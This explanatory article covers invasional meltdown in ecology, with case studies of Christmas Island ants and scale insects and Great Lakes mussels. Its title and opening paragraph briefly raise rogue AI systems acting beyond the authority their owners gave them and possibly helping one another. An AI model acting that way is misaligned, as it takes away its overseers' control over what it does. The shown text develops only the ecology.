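# Invasional meltdown: when invasive species help each other, and whether rogue AI systems could do the same

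## What invasional meltdown means and how it would show itself

Invasional meltdown is the hypothesis in ecology that when people bring many foreign species into the same place, the newcomers help one another to establish, spread and do harm, so the invasions and their effects accumulate at a growing rate. Ecologists call a species introduced, or non-native, if people have carried it outside its native range, on purpose or by accident. Introduced species that establish and spread are invaders. A warden who finds one pest on an island would like to know whether it will help or hinder other invaders. The same question arises for malicious programs that infect the same computers, and for AI systems that act outside the authority their owners gave them.

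### The older view: a community that fills up

In classical ecological theory, invasions should slow down over time. Ecologists usually trace this idea, called biotic resistance, to the British zoologist Charles Elton's 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. A community with many species is more likely to contain a competitor, predator or disease that can keep a newcomer from establishing. Each new species may also resist the next, so the rate of establishment should fall as species accumulate.

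Case (1990), in *Invasion resistance arises in strongly interacting species-rich model competition communities*, put the idea into mathematics. He assembled stable communities of competing species using Lotka–Volterra equations (the standard equations for populations that hold back each other's growth), varied the number of residents and the strength of their interactions, and then tried to invade them with randomly constructed newcomers. In a model of this kind, a rare newcomer increases only if

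α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + … < K

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of each resident species, K is the number of newcomers the place could support if it were empty, and each α is the strength with which one resident individual holds the newcomer back. With more residents or larger α's, the sum on the left tends to grow until it exceeds K and the newcomer dies out. Case found resistance where communities were rich in species and the interactions were strong.

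But every α in a competition model is zero or positive, so no resident can help a newcomer directly. Case showed that competition is enough to slow invasions, though not how often real newcomers meet competition rather than help. If some α's are negative, meaning that those residents help the newcomer, an extra species can lower the sum. Invasional meltdown is roughly the claim that negative α's are common enough among introduced species to matter.

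Later work has also shown that having more species does not always make a community more resistant to invasion. In the experiments and simulations of *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025), communities with more species were easier to invade than those with fewer under the same conditions, because their populations more often kept fluctuating. Stronger interactions and a larger pool of species still made invasion less likely in the simulations, as Case would have expected.

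*Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) notes that Elton himself described one invader helping another in 1927, when he wrote about European starlings spreading the seeds of English blackberry in New Zealand. In the 1980s F. G. Howarth, writing about Hawaii, reasoned that introduced species create openings that further introduced species can fill, and the historian Alfred Crosby described the livestock, weeds, insects and germs of European colonists as a team. Facilitation is the general word for any interaction in which one species increases another's chance of establishing, numbers, spread or impact. Even so, it stayed at the edge of ecological theory.

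### The 1999 definition

Daniel Simberloff, an ecologist at the University of Tennessee, and his doctoral student Betsy Von Holle introduced the term "invasional meltdown" in a 1999 review, *Positive interactions of nonindigenous species*. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Simberloff and Von Holle 1999*, Von Holle recalled that the project began with synergy, in which two invaders together have a greater impact than the sum of their separate impacts. She thought the term came out of a working group of invasion biologists in Santa Barbara. It was modeled on genetic or "mutational" meltdown, in which a small population gathers harmful mutations, shrinks, and so gathers them faster.

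Simberloff and Von Holle defined invasional meltdown as a process in which introduced species "facilitate one another's invasion in various ways", raising their odds of survival, their ecological impact, or both. They inferred from this "an accelerating accumulation of introduced species and effects", rather than the slowdown expected from biotic resistance.

The rate at which invasive species accumulate doesn't by itself show whether they help each other. The rate can rise just because more ships arrive, and it can fall if invaders help each other a little but compete a lot.

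Other writers have kept different parts of the definition. Jeschke and colleagues (2012) describe the hypothesis as the claim that invaders already present facilitate further ones, with no mention of acceleration. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, focuses on impacts, which interactions between species amplify through feedback loops. Simberloff (2015), in *Two's company?*, complained that many authors use the term for any place with a lot of invaders, or even for one very destructive invader, while others take the nuclear analogy literally and look for a chain of triggered events. It is therefore useful to check which meaning an ecologist has in mind when reporting a meltdown.

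### Kinds of help

Ecologists classify interactions between two species by the sign of the effect on each. In a mutualism (+/+), both gain. European buckthorn, a shrub that invades North American woods, appears to have a mutualism with the European nightcrawler, an introduced earthworm. In a commensalism (+/0), one gains and the other is unaffected. Von Holle found a likely example on Cape Cod. Few introduced plants grow in the poor, dry soil there, but she saw many underneath black locust, a tree that adds nitrogen to the soil. She saw no sign that they benefited the tree in return.

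Facilitation can, surprisingly, include +/− interactions, which cover predation, parasitism and grazing. If an introduced predator establishes more easily, or reaches higher numbers, because it can eat introduced prey, then the prey has facilitated the predator's invasion, even though the prey is harmed. Often the harm is very small. Ricciardi and Simberloff point to the round goby, an introduced fish that feeds on introduced zebra mussels. Where predators are sparse, or the prey breeds fast enough to replace its losses, predation barely affects the prey population, and they call such a case a virtual commensalism.

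One invasive species can help another directly, as when a starling carries a seed, or indirectly, through a third species or the physical surroundings. In Australia, the yellow-spotted monitor, a large native lizard, dies from eating toxic cane toads, and feral cats, which the lizard competed with and preyed on, have become more abundant. European earthworms raise the nitrogen in North American forest soils, which helps Japanese barberry invade. The helper doesn't need to touch the species it helps in either case, so a researcher who watches pairs of species interact will miss the effect. Early tallies of positive interactions did not emphasize indirect help, but Ricciardi and Simberloff say it plays a major part in the few cases where an entire ecosystem changed.

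Help can also be obligate, meaning the newcomer fails without it, or facultative, meaning it only improves the newcomer's odds. A plant that sets no seed without one particular pollinator needs obligate help. In some ecosystems, facultative help is more common than obligate help. A partner can also be unnecessary at one stage and essential at a later one. Yellow crazy ants lived on Christmas Island at low numbers for decades before a partnership with scale insects apparently made them superabundant.

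### Secondary invasion

O'Loughlin and Green (2017), in *Secondary invasion*, use the term "secondary invasion" for the obligate case, in which an invader's success is "completely contingent" on an earlier one. The earlier, or primary, invader has altered something in the ecosystem that kept the newcomer from succeeding. They compare this to secondary infection in medicine, where one pathogen weakens the body and another gets in. They describe two forms. In a true entry, the newcomer cannot enter the community until the primary invader has removed the barrier. In a population release, the newcomer is already there in small numbers and multiplies once the barrier is gone.

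A population release is hard to tell from an ordinary lag, since many introduced species stay rare for a long time and then increase for reasons unrelated to other invaders. *Mimosa pigra*, an introduced shrub, lived harmlessly in tropical Australia for a century before it spread rapidly. Introduced water buffalo established in the area at about the time the spread began, and the rate of spread correlated strongly with buffalo numbers. W. M. Lonsdale, who studied the invasion, nonetheless attributed the spread to floodwater carrying the seeds. O'Loughlin and Green leave the case open. To settle such a case, they would want to know when each species arrived, how its population changed, how the species interact, and how the community changed over the same period, but few places have records of all of these.

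Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Secondary invasion re‐redefined*, objected that the definition was too narrow. They treated invader-contingent invasion, which fails without the earlier invader, as a special case of invader-facilitated invasion. O'Loughlin and Green (2018), in *Secondary invasion un‐undefined*, defended their usage as clearer. The distinction matters for control efforts, though much of the dispute is about terminology. Removing the primary invader should control both species if the newcomer depends wholly on it and the ecosystem recovers, but a newcomer whose odds were merely improved may well stay.

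O'Loughlin and Green also reserve "invasional meltdown" for direct mutualism between two invaders. Ricciardi and Simberloff count one-way and indirect help too, which makes secondary invasion one way a meltdown can proceed. Their broader usage is closer to the original, since Simberloff and Von Holle made clear in 1999 that an interaction qualified even if it helped one species and had no effect on the other.

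### Five claims, from easy to hard

It helps to pull apart the claims that people make under the name of meltdown. Here they are in rough order of difficulty:

1. One invader benefits an individual of another introduced species.
2. The benefit raises the other species' population.
3. The help is mutual.
4. Help links three or more invaders.
5. The rate of invasion, or the total impact, accelerates.

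A researcher can establish claim 1 in an afternoon of fieldwork by watching a bee visit a flower or a bird swallow a berry. Claim 2 is much harder to establish. Suppose a plant drops a thousand seeds on a patch with room for ten seedlings. An introduced bee that doubles the seed crop has benefited the plant, but there will still be only ten seedlings. The bee increases the plant's population only if a shortage of pollination was limiting it, and finding that out takes substantial research. Similarly, ants that drive predators away from an introduced scale insect increase the insect's population only if predators were limiting it.

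The order isn't strict. One invader can help a dozen others and get nothing back, which satisfies claim 4 without claim 3.

In one well-studied case, Ricciardi and Simberloff describe a web of eleven Eurasian species in North America that includes buckthorn, a shrub. The nightcrawler, an earthworm, promotes buckthorn, and starlings may spread its seeds. Buckthorn in turn provides resources for two crop pests, a rust fungus of oats and the soybean aphid. Introduced beetles and a parasitic wasp exploit the aphid, and an Asian flatworm preys on the earthworm. The network is impressive (claim 4), but the evidence for population effects is patchier, since researchers have assumed, rather than measured, that the aphid raised the regional numbers of its introduced enemies. Ricciardi and Simberloff call the web a potential case of meltdown because it doesn't by itself establish that these interactions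 sped up invasions.

The argument over what counts as proof reached a critical point in 2006, when Simberloff (2006) reviewed his own hypothesis in *Invasional meltdown 6 years later* and ecologist Jessica Gurevitch responded with a commentary, *Meltdowns, snowballs and positive feedbacks*. Ricciardi and Simberloff later reduced the controversy to two questions. The first is whether the observed cases of help change any species' population. The second is how often such help matters compared with other forces acting at the same time, such as biotic resistance or an invader's escape from its natural enemies.

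On the first question, Simberloff cited several experiments with strong evidence of a population-level effect. He conceded most of the rest. Proven cases in which two invaders each promote the other were scarce, though in many well-documented cases at least one partner gained. A full meltdown, in which invaders helping each other causes an accelerating rise in invaders and impacts, had "yet to be conclusively demonstrated". In the great majority of suggested examples, people had observed individuals of two species over a short period (claim 1 in the list above) and inferred a plausible long-term story (claim 5).

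Von Holle thought the main point of the exchange was that researchers find one species benefiting another but don't document the benefit in return, which she told Sridhar "would be the invasional meltdown part". That is stricter than the 1999 paper, in which one-way help was enough. She also thought the exchange might have been premature, since interactions this complicated take longer than five or six years to find and document.

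Simberloff pointed out in 2015 that nobody has proven the consequences for populations or communities in most recorded cases of competition and predation either. Ecologists who demand such proof of facilitation should demand it of biotic resistance as well. Applying the same standard to both, however, doesn't supply the missing evidence. In 2025, he and Ricciardi still wrote that ecologists had rarely demonstrated an acceleration caused by many species helping each other, and they gave Christmas Island as the best documented exception.

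### Why acceleration alone proves nothing

A toy model with invented numbers shows what claim 5 would look like and why it is so hard to demonstrate. Ten new species arrive on an island every decade, and each establishes with probability 0.1 + cN, where N is the number of introduced species established at the start of the decade. These species help newcomers establish if c is positive, hinder them if c is negative, and make no difference if c is zero. On average, 10 × (0.1 + cN), or 1 + 10cN, of the new species establish in that decade.

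With c = +0.02, the first decade adds 1 species, the second adds 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, and the third adds 1 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.44. Each later decade also adds 20% more than the one before. With c = 0, no species helps another, but growing trade can produce the same increases. If 10 species arrive in the first decade, 12 in the second and 14.4 in the third, and a tenth of them establish, those decades also add 1, 1.2 and 1.44 species.

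| Established after | c = +0.02 | c = 0 | c = −0.02 | c = 0, arrivals growing 20% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 decades | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 decades | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 decades | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 decades | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

The second and last columns are identical to any number of decimal places. A biologist who knows only when each species established cannot tell a meltdown from the effect of a busier port. Ecologists call the number of species introduced to a place in a given time its colonization pressure, and Ricciardi and Simberloff say it should serve as the null model, the explanation to rule out before accepting any other.

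The success rate would distinguish the two columns. In the fifth decade, about 21% of arrivals establish in the model with help, compared with 10% in the model with growing trade. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many species arrived and failed, but failed introductions often leave no trace. Even a rising success rate would only suggest that invaders are helping each other, because a warmer climate, or ships coming from waters with more similar conditions, could also produce it. Experiments and removals are therefore important because they can show whether one invader affects how well another does.

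Suppose instead that just one species does all the helping. It establishes at the end of the second decade and raises the chance of every later arrival from 0.1 to 0.2. The count after each decade is then 1, 2, 4, 6, 8. That is more species than in any column of the table, but after the second decade the island gains a steady two species a decade. For acceleration to continue, the helped species must become helpers themselves, or the one helper must keep growing in numbers and influence. Even then, acceleration must eventually stop, because with c = +0.02 every arrival succeeds from the fourteenth decade onward, and the island then gains a constant ten species a decade.

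Impact needs its own null model, because five established species will generally do more harm than two even without synergy. To show synergy, a researcher has to measure what each invader does alone and compare the sum of those effects with their joint effect. If there is synergy, total harm can accelerate even while species accumulate at a steady pace, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of species, from ten pairs among five species to forty-five among ten.

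### Five proposed mechanisms

If something beyond colonization pressure is at work, there are several ways it could operate. Ricciardi and Simberloff propose five, and grade the evidence for each:

- Generalized facilitation: introduced species of any origin help each other often enough to speed up the accumulation of invaders (limited evidence).
- Keystone facilitation: a single invader alters resources or habitat and sets off a series of facilitations (supported).
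- Coevolved species assembly: successive introductions reunite species that evolved together elsewhere and so coexist more easily (supported, with few formal tests).
- Punctuated meltdown: bursts of facilitated invasion alternate with quiet periods, until a disturbance or a new invader starts the next burst (limited evidence).
- Native/non-native facilitation chains: help passes from one invader to another through native species in between (supported).

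For the mechanisms graded "supported", field surveys and experiments have shown that the help occurs, sometimes reaching several species at once, which is evidence for claims 2 to 4. The original 1999 proposal, the first entry on the list, is graded "limited" because studies of pairs are common but studies of whole communities transformed by invaders helping each other are rare.

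## Christmas Island: yellow crazy ants and scale insects

Christmas Island, the best documented candidate for a full meltdown, is an Australian territory of 135 square kilometers in the Indian Ocean. Rainforest covers about three-quarters of it. The dominant animal on the forest floor is the red land crab, which lives only here and, in smaller numbers, on the Cocos Islands. It eats so many fallen leaves and seedlings that much of the ground is bare. In Popular Science's *Millions of crabs scuttle across this island every year*, Brendan Tiernan, who coordinates threatened-species work at the national park, says the floor "looks like it's been raked".

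The yellow crazy ant reached the island by accident early in the twentieth century. The New Daily's *Christmas Island delighted to be overrun by massive red crab invasion* (2022) dates the ant's detection to the 1920s. For decades it stayed rare and had no obvious effect on native wildlife. In 1989, biologists found the first supercolony, a population with many queens and thousands of workers per square meter. Supercolonies spread from the mid-1990s. *Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) reports that by 2001 they covered about 25 square kilometers, a quarter of the island's rainforest, and had killed an estimated 10 to 15 million crabs.

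Large numbers of ants attack a crab together, spraying formic acid over its eyes and mouthparts. The crab usually dies within 48 hours, and the ants eat it and nest in its burrow. They also kill crabs that live far away, because many cross a supercolony on their yearly walk to the sea to breed. Some patches of forest have therefore lost nearly all their crabs without ever having had a supercolony. Ecologists on the island call these patches "ghosted".

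### Honeydew from the canopy

A supercolony needs a lot of food, and much of it comes from scale insects. These small insects settle on a plant, suck its sap and excrete the surplus sugar as a liquid called honeydew. Ants that drink the honeydew commonly guard the insects from predators and parasites. *Diversity, endemism and origins of scale insects on a tropical oceanic island* (Neumann, O'Dowd and colleagues, 2016) identifies 28 species of scale insect on Christmas Island and singles out four honeydew producers: the yellow lac scale and three soft scales.

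O'Dowd and colleagues recorded the lac scale on at least 21 tree species and a soft scale, *Coccus celatus*, on at least 10, including most of the dominant canopy trees. They also noted that partnerships often form between ant and scale insect species with no shared evolutionary history.

The soft scale was an introduced species, but in 2003 the team classed the lac scale as cryptogenic, meaning that nobody knew whether it was native. If it were native, the ant's main partner wouldn't be an invader. Parks Australia, the government agency that manages the national park, now describes the lac scale as non-native.

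### Forest with and without supercolonies

O'Dowd and colleagues sampled the forest in the dry seasons of 1998 and 1999. They chose six one-hectare sites that the ants had invaded and paired each with an uninvaded site of similar structure within 200 meters. At every site they marked out five four-by-four-meter plots, 60 in all. There they counted crab burrows, dead crabs and seedlings, and estimated how much of the ground leaf litter covered. They also wrapped sticky tape around the trunks of five canopy trees per site to catch ants, and pulled down branches with a slingshot and line to count scale insects.

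| Average per site | Invaded by ants | Uninvaded |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows per 80 m² | 2.3 | 95.7 |
| Dead crabs per 80 m² | 51.8 | 0 |
| Ground under leaf litter | 87% | 43% |
| Seedlings per 80 m² | 1,376 | 45 |
| Seedling species per 80 m² | 22 | 6 |
| Ants per 100 cm² of trunk | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 115 | 8 |
| Scale insects per leaf | 123 | 7 |
| Shoots with new growth | 73% | 96% |

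On the ground, the invaded forest had about one-fortieth as many crab burrows and thirty times as many seedlings as uninvaded forest. It also had more species of seedling, so the invasion increased diversity by one common measure. In the canopy, however, branches were dying back on 51% of the trees at invaded sites (146 of 286), compared with 18% at uninvaded sites (53 of 294). Scale insects drain sap from the trees, and their honeydew feeds a black film of sooty mold that blocks light from the leaves.

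*Inocarpus fagifer*, a common nitrogen-fixing tree, suffered losses among both seedlings and grown trees. It made up 24% of seedlings on the uninvaded plots, or about 64 plants. The team found only 10 on the invaded plots, although seedlings overall were much more abundant there. At two invaded sites, the team counted 24 dead standing trees, of which 21 were *Inocarpus*.

The team couldn't choose where the ants went, so the invaded forest might already have been different. This seems unlikely, because the ants had reached these sites only one or two years earlier, and the mix of canopy trees, most of them much older than the invasion, didn't differ between invaded and uninvaded sites. Earlier experiments also support the crabs' role in these changes. When ecologists removed crabs from plots of 25 square meters with no supercolony, seedlings and litter changed in the same way.

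The comparison can't show whether the ants caused the outbreaks of scale insects or the scale insects attracted the ants. It also doesn't establish synergy in the strict sense, although O'Dowd and colleagues use the word. To do that, they would have needed to compare forest where both were dense with forest where only the ants were dense and forest where only the scale insects were.

### Do the ants and scales depend on each other?

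In *Collapse of an ant-scale mutualism in a rainforest on Christmas Island*, Abbott and Green (2007) tested what the ants do for the scale insects by using toxic bait to remove the ants from patches of forest of 9 to 35 hectares. Within 11 weeks, ant activity on the ground and on tree trunks had fallen by 98 to 100%, while activity on the control plots hadn't changed. The density of scale insects in the canopy then fell by 100%, which Abbott and Green attribute to the loss of the ants.

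This is unusually strong evidence for a population effect (claim 2 on the list in the previous section), because it covers whole stands of forest rather than a few caged branches, and the scales disappeared rather than just thinning out. Scale insects feed on sap in the canopy and don't eat bait, so the loss of the ants that guarded them is a more likely cause than direct poisoning by the insecticide.

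The evidence that the ants need the scales is less direct. O'Dowd and colleagues saw that most foragers returning from the canopy had swollen, translucent abdomens, a sign that they were full of honeydew, and that supercolonies and scale insect outbreaks occurred in the same places. These observations show that honeydew is an important food, but not how many ants there would be without it. Finding that out requires removing the scales while leaving the ants alone, which is roughly what the park has been attempting since 2016 with a parasitic wasp. The mutualism (claim 3) is therefore well supported, although the evidence is experimental for the scales' need for the ants and mostly observational for the reverse.

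### Why the ants stayed rare for so long

Nobody knows for certain what changed in the late 1980s. O'Dowd and colleagues suggested that the ant's impact may depend on "serial introductions of different scale insect species". The ant would then have lived at low numbers until the right scale insects arrived. If so, its rise was itself a secondary invasion. Testing this would require knowing when each scale insect arrived, and in 2003 the team couldn't say whether the lac scale was introduced at all. Other possible explanations include a run of favorable weather or the slow growth of a small population.

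Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the trigger could be hard to find. Suppose 100 ants can guard enough scale insects to feed a further 100 × g ants, and those ants guard enough to feed 100 × g² more, and so on. When g is less than 1, the total settles at

100 + 100g + 100g² + … = 100 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the population levels off at 200 ants, and with g = 0.9 at 1,000. Once g reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the ants multiply until they run out of trees or nest sites. One more species of scale insect or a slightly better season might raise g from 0.9 to 1. An observer would see little change for decades and then a population explosion.

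A manager can break up a supercolony without killing every scale insect, because pushing g back below 1 is enough. But if four species supply honeydew, suppressing only one of them may not lower g that far.

### Snails in the crabs' absence

Red crabs had been keeping out some introduced plants and snails, and in 2003 O'Dowd and colleagues predicted that secondary invasions would speed up in forest that had lost its crabs. The first test, *Invasional meltdown* (Green, O'Dowd and colleagues, 2011), combined feeding experiments with a model of the giant African land snail's spread across the island. In the study, an ant supercolony raised the probability of invasion by the snail 253-fold. Where crabs were still abundant, they ate the snails and impeded the invasion.

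The 253-fold figure compares the chance that snails invade forest with ant supercolonies to the chance that they invade the forest used for comparison. It doesn't measure how many snails there are or how much harm they do. Since no probability can be greater than 1, the chance in the comparison forest must have been at most 1 in 253, or about 0.4%. A rise from 0.1% to about 25% would produce the same ratio. The figure is so large partly because the snail hardly ever gets into forest with crabs.

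Losing the crabs removes a predator of snails, but it also lets leaf litter pile up, which gives snails food and shelter. A survey of invaded forest can't separate the two effects because they occur together. O'Loughlin and Green (2016) separated them by experiment in *Habitat augmentation drives secondary invasion*, using the island's many smaller snails. These snails can enter intact forest, but earlier surveys had found far more of them in invaded forest.

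They worked at two sites during the wet season of 2013. At the first, crabs had always been abundant, and the researchers tried to turn it into good snail habitat by fencing crabs out of some plots and adding litter to others. The second site was ghosted forest, and there they tried to undo the effects of the invasion by fencing crabs in, three to a plot, and keeping leaves out. Each site had ten blocks of four plots, so that every block contained all four combinations:

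- crabs and little litter, as in intact forest
- crabs and plenty of litter
- no crabs and little litter
- no crabs and plenty of litter, as in forest that the ants have emptied

Crabs eat leaf litter faster than it falls, so to maintain the second combination the researchers had to keep adding handfuls of leaves. They first dried and sieved some of these to remove any snails.

The experiment yielded 47,625 snails of 17 species over five months, and their numbers depended on the amount of litter. At the site with crabs, plots with plenty of litter had about four times as many snails as the untouched plots, whether or not crabs could get in. At the ghosted site, plots with little litter had about a quarter as many as the untouched ones, again with or without crabs. Fencing crabs out while keeping litter low had no clear effect.

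The likely reason is that most of the snails were too small for a large crab's blunt claws. More than 95% were under two millimeters long. When O'Loughlin and Green set out plastic beads, crabs took more than half of those wider than 10 millimeters and less than a fifth of those 6 millimeters or under. The researchers then tethered live snails to plates. The crabs took more than half of the snails from each of the four largest species, including young giant African snails, and none from the two smallest.

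The evidence suggests that the giant snail gains mainly from the loss of a predator, while the tiny snails gain from the extra litter. Neither of the 2013 sites had giant African snails, so the litter result doesn't count against the earlier finding. In both cases the ants help the snails indirectly, by killing crabs. The ghosted forest is good evidence of this, because tiny snails are very abundant there even though it never had a supercolony.

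O'Loughlin and Green call the result a secondary invasion by a whole community of snails. They mention only briefly that 73% of the snails at the ghosted site belonged to a single species of *Georissa* whose origin is unknown. If that species is native, most of the snails that benefited there weren't invaders. The case that introduced snails were helped still holds, since 13 of the 17 species were invasive and one of those made up 55% of the snails at the site with crabs.

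The chain from scale insects to ants to snails supports claim 4, that help can link three or more invaders. Claim 5, acceleration, is harder to support. The ghosted site had more than five times as many snails as the site with crabs, but O'Loughlin and Green found 16 species at each. Among small snails, at least, losing the crabs seems to have made existing invaders more numerous without adding new ones. The giant African snail is a better example of an extra species getting in. Neither result shows whether the island as a whole gained introduced species faster after 1989 than before.

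The case for accelerating impact is stronger. Within a couple of years of the ants' arrival at a site, the crabs died, the forest floor filled with seedlings and the canopy began to die back. But the speed comes mostly from one very abundant ant species, which is closer to keystone facilitation than to many invaders helping each other.

### Poison and wasps

If the ants and the lac scale sustain each other, attacking either one should reduce both. Managers on the island have tried both approaches. Chemical control of the ants began in 2001 and slowed the crabs' decline, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. Helicopters began dropping bait in September 2002. Staff have surveyed a grid of 980 points every two years since 2001 to decide where to bait and to see whether native species recover afterward, according to Christmas Island National Park's *The 2007 Island Wide Survey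 Report*.

Bait kills the ants quickly, but they return from remote parts of the island, and rangers have to bait again within a few years. The bait has also killed some crabs. Parks Australia and La Trobe University therefore looked for a way to cut off the ants' sugar. They chose *Tachardiaephagus somervillei*, a Malaysian wasp about two millimeters long that kills the yellow lac scale by laying eggs inside it and attacks nothing else on the island. *Production and export of the parasitoid Tachardiaephagus somervilli* (Ong, O'Dowd and Green, 2019) describes how the wasps were reared for export. Almost all of them survived the trip.

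The release of the wasps began in 2016, and the reports since then don't entirely agree. In *Micro-wasps take on crazy-ant colonies*, a 2018 news release, Judy West of Parks Australia said that the wasps had survived in the trees above supercolonies and spread up to 1.6 kilometers, but that any fall in ant numbers would take time. In 2019, after an increase in crab deaths, Parks Australia monitored the whole island, found supercolonies along most of the coast, and concluded that the wasp hadn't had time to take full effect. Staff spent the next six months baiting.

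On an undated page, Parks Australia reports that there are fewer lac scales but that "we don't know for sure" how this has affected the supercolonies. Popular Science reports more confidently that monitoring showed within a few years that the wasp was working and ant numbers were down. By October 2025, Australian Associated Press was reporting that the wasp had suppressed the lac scale but that the ants were using other foods. Tiernan thought the park had made "a significant impact" but had not won the war.

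Parks Australia also still uses drones to drop bait on supercolonies. It treated more than 56 hectares this way in 2023 and targeted another 76 in August 2024. Comparing these figures with the 2,500 hectares that supercolonies covered in 2001 doesn't show how far the ants have declined, because the area treated may differ from the area infested.

Poisoning the ants showed clearly whether the scales need them, but the wasp's release has shown less clearly whether the ants need the scales. If ants persist where the lac scale has nearly gone, they can't depend entirely on that species, but they may still depend on honeydew, which they can get from the soft scales that the wasp doesn't attack. A fall in ant numbers would also be hard to interpret, because rangers have been poisoning supercolonies throughout.

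### Who gets the credit for the crabs?

The crab population has increased. In *Red crabs begin annual march to sea on Australia's Christmas Island*, an AFP report published by The Standard, conservationists said it had recovered from around 50 million to more than 100 million, and credited control of the ants. They didn't say how much of the recovery was due to the bait and how much to the wasp. *Christmas cheer as the red crabs march begins*, a ministerial statement from Australia's environment department (DCCEEW), mentions both.

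A third possible explanation is chance variation in how many larvae survive at sea. Each female releases about 100,000 eggs into the ocean, where the larvae spend about four weeks. Nobody knows why vast numbers of baby crabs return in some years and almost none in others. Ten million females would release a trillion eggs, so a small change in the larvae's survival could easily outweigh anything that happens in the forest. Tiernan told Popular Science that a series of enormous returns over the past decade had markedly increased the population.

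These returns can greatly affect population estimates. In early 2022, the park put the population at 190 million, up from 40 to 50 million over the previous two decades. The Newcastle Herald's *Record numbers of crabs inundate Christmas Island* reported that about 120 million of them were juveniles. That leaves about 70 million older crabs, which is still an increase, but a much smaller one. In Der Standard's *Die Weihnachtsinsel-Krabben marschieren wieder in Rekordzahl*, Tanya Detto, who coordinates the island's invasive species program, expected many of the young to die and the total to settle at around 120 million.

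Young crabs spend four or five years in the forest before they join the migration, so most of the juveniles counted in early 2022 had come ashore since about 2017. The wasp probably did little to help any that arrived before 2019, given what the monitoring found that year. Detto pointed out that the causes also overlap, because adults that don't meet a supercolony are more likely to live long enough to produce eggs. Ant control may have increased the number of eggs released into the sea, and good years there then helped more of them survive to become crabs.

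How fully the crabs have recovered depends on the baseline. Detto put the population at 120 million before the ants became a problem. O'Dowd and colleagues described 10 to 15 million dead crabs as a quarter to a third of the population, which implies a total of 30 to 60 million. The population is now close to Detto's figure and far above the range implied by O'Dowd and colleagues.

Rangers could separate the effects of the wasp and the poison by leaving some supercolonies unbaited, half with wasps and half without, and counting ants for several years. But the ants would keep killing crabs in the meantime.

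## The Great Lakes: zebra mussels and other species from the Black and Caspian Seas

The Great Lakes of North America are a better place than Christmas Island to look for an accelerating rate of invasion (claim 5). A few species transformed a forest on Christmas Island, whereas nearly 190 have invaded the Great Lakes over two centuries, and biologists have recorded roughly when each one appeared.

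Many of the recent arrivals are Ponto-Caspian, meaning they come from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas. They include two small freshwater mussels, the zebra and the quagga; the round goby, a bottom-dwelling fish; and *Echinogammarus ischnus*, a shrimp-like amphipod.

These species crossed the Atlantic in ballast water. A ship carrying little cargo pumps water into its tanks to stay stable and discharges it when it loads. *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, an article in The Conversation by Anthony Ricciardi of McGill University, describes how the zebra mussel arrived. In the mid-1980s, a cargo ship left eastern Europe with mussel larvae in its ballast water, passed through the St. Lawrence Seaway and emptied some of the water at a port in the lakes. The modern Seaway opened to large ocean-going ships in 1959. From then until 2006, biologists found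 a newly established invader every six to seven months on average, and nearly two-thirds of these species had come in ballast water.

### From mussels to gobies

The zebra mussel was first recorded in North America in 1986 and the quagga mussel in 1988. In *Facilitative interactions among aquatic invaders* (2001), Ricciardi described how the two mussels help other invaders. They make the water clearer by filtering out particles as they feed. In Lake St. Clair and in Saginaw Bay on Lake Huron, the extra light helped water plants grow, including introduced ones such as Eurasian watermilfoil. The plants give young mussels a surface to settle on and help them disperse, so Ricciardi classed the relationship between mussel and milfoil as a mutualism.

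Mussel shells also form beds full of crevices, and the mussels' droppings feed the animals that live there. In Lake Erie, the biomass of the amphipod *Echinogammarus* increased 20-fold. Mussels also spread over fine sediment in the west of the lake, and the amphipod followed them onto ground that had been unsuitable for it. In the St. Lawrence River, the European faucet snail tripled in abundance where mussels were dense. The snail grazes on the film that grows on mussel shells, which keeps down sponges that can smother the mussels.

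A mussel bed can feed round gobies at two stages of life. In their native range, young gobies eat mostly amphipods from the same group as *Echinogammarus*, while adults prefer mussels. Vanderploeg, Nalepa and colleagues credit the mussels with helping both the amphipod and the goby spread rapidly. It is less certain how much the goby needs mussels. Studies of gut contents may overstate the mussels' share of its diet, because shells stay in the gut longer than soft prey does.

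### Counting pairs of invaders

To find out whether such help was typical, Ricciardi searched the literature for evidence of interactions between pairs of introduced species in the lakes. He found 101 pairs and classified each interaction by its effect on both species, leaving out indirect effects. Where one species both helped and harmed another, he estimated the net effect if he had enough information and otherwise dropped the pair.

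| Kind of interaction | Effect on the two species | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | +/+ | 3 |
| Commensalism | +/0 | 14 |
| Exploitation, such as predation or parasitism | +/− | 73 |
| Amensalism, in which one is harmed and the other unaffected | −/0 | 4 |
| Antagonism, such as competition | −/− | 7 |

Ricciardi concluded that positive interactions were more common than purely negative ones, because one or both species gain and neither loses in 17 pairs, while one or both lose and neither gains in 11. The margin is small enough that, if the two kinds were equally common, a random sample of 28 pairs would contain 17 or more positive ones about one time in six. The counts also depend on treating zebra and quagga mussels as separate species. Four animals that live on mussel beds are listed once with each mussel, and combining the two mussels reduces the counts to 13 positive pairs and 9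 negative ones.

Most of the list consists of the 73 pairs in which one species gains and the other loses. Ricciardi argued that these aren't purely negative, since one invader gains and the other is often barely harmed. In 25 of them, the newcomer gained, so the earlier invader may have helped it get established. But counting effects on single species instead of pairs gives 93 cases of help and 91 of harm. Whether help outweighs harm therefore depends on how strong each effect is, which the tally doesn't measure.

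### Did invasions speed up?

The tally bears mostly on claims 1 and 2. For claim 5, Ricciardi looked at when biologists had found the 162 introduced species in his records. They found 40 in the first half of the twentieth century and 76 in the second. An upward-bending curve fitted the running total slightly better than a straight line, explaining 4% more of the variation. Ricciardi also looked for published tests of biotic resistance to establishment in aquatic communities. He found only four, and judged that two supported it. He concluded that meltdown explained the history of the lakes better than biotic resistance.

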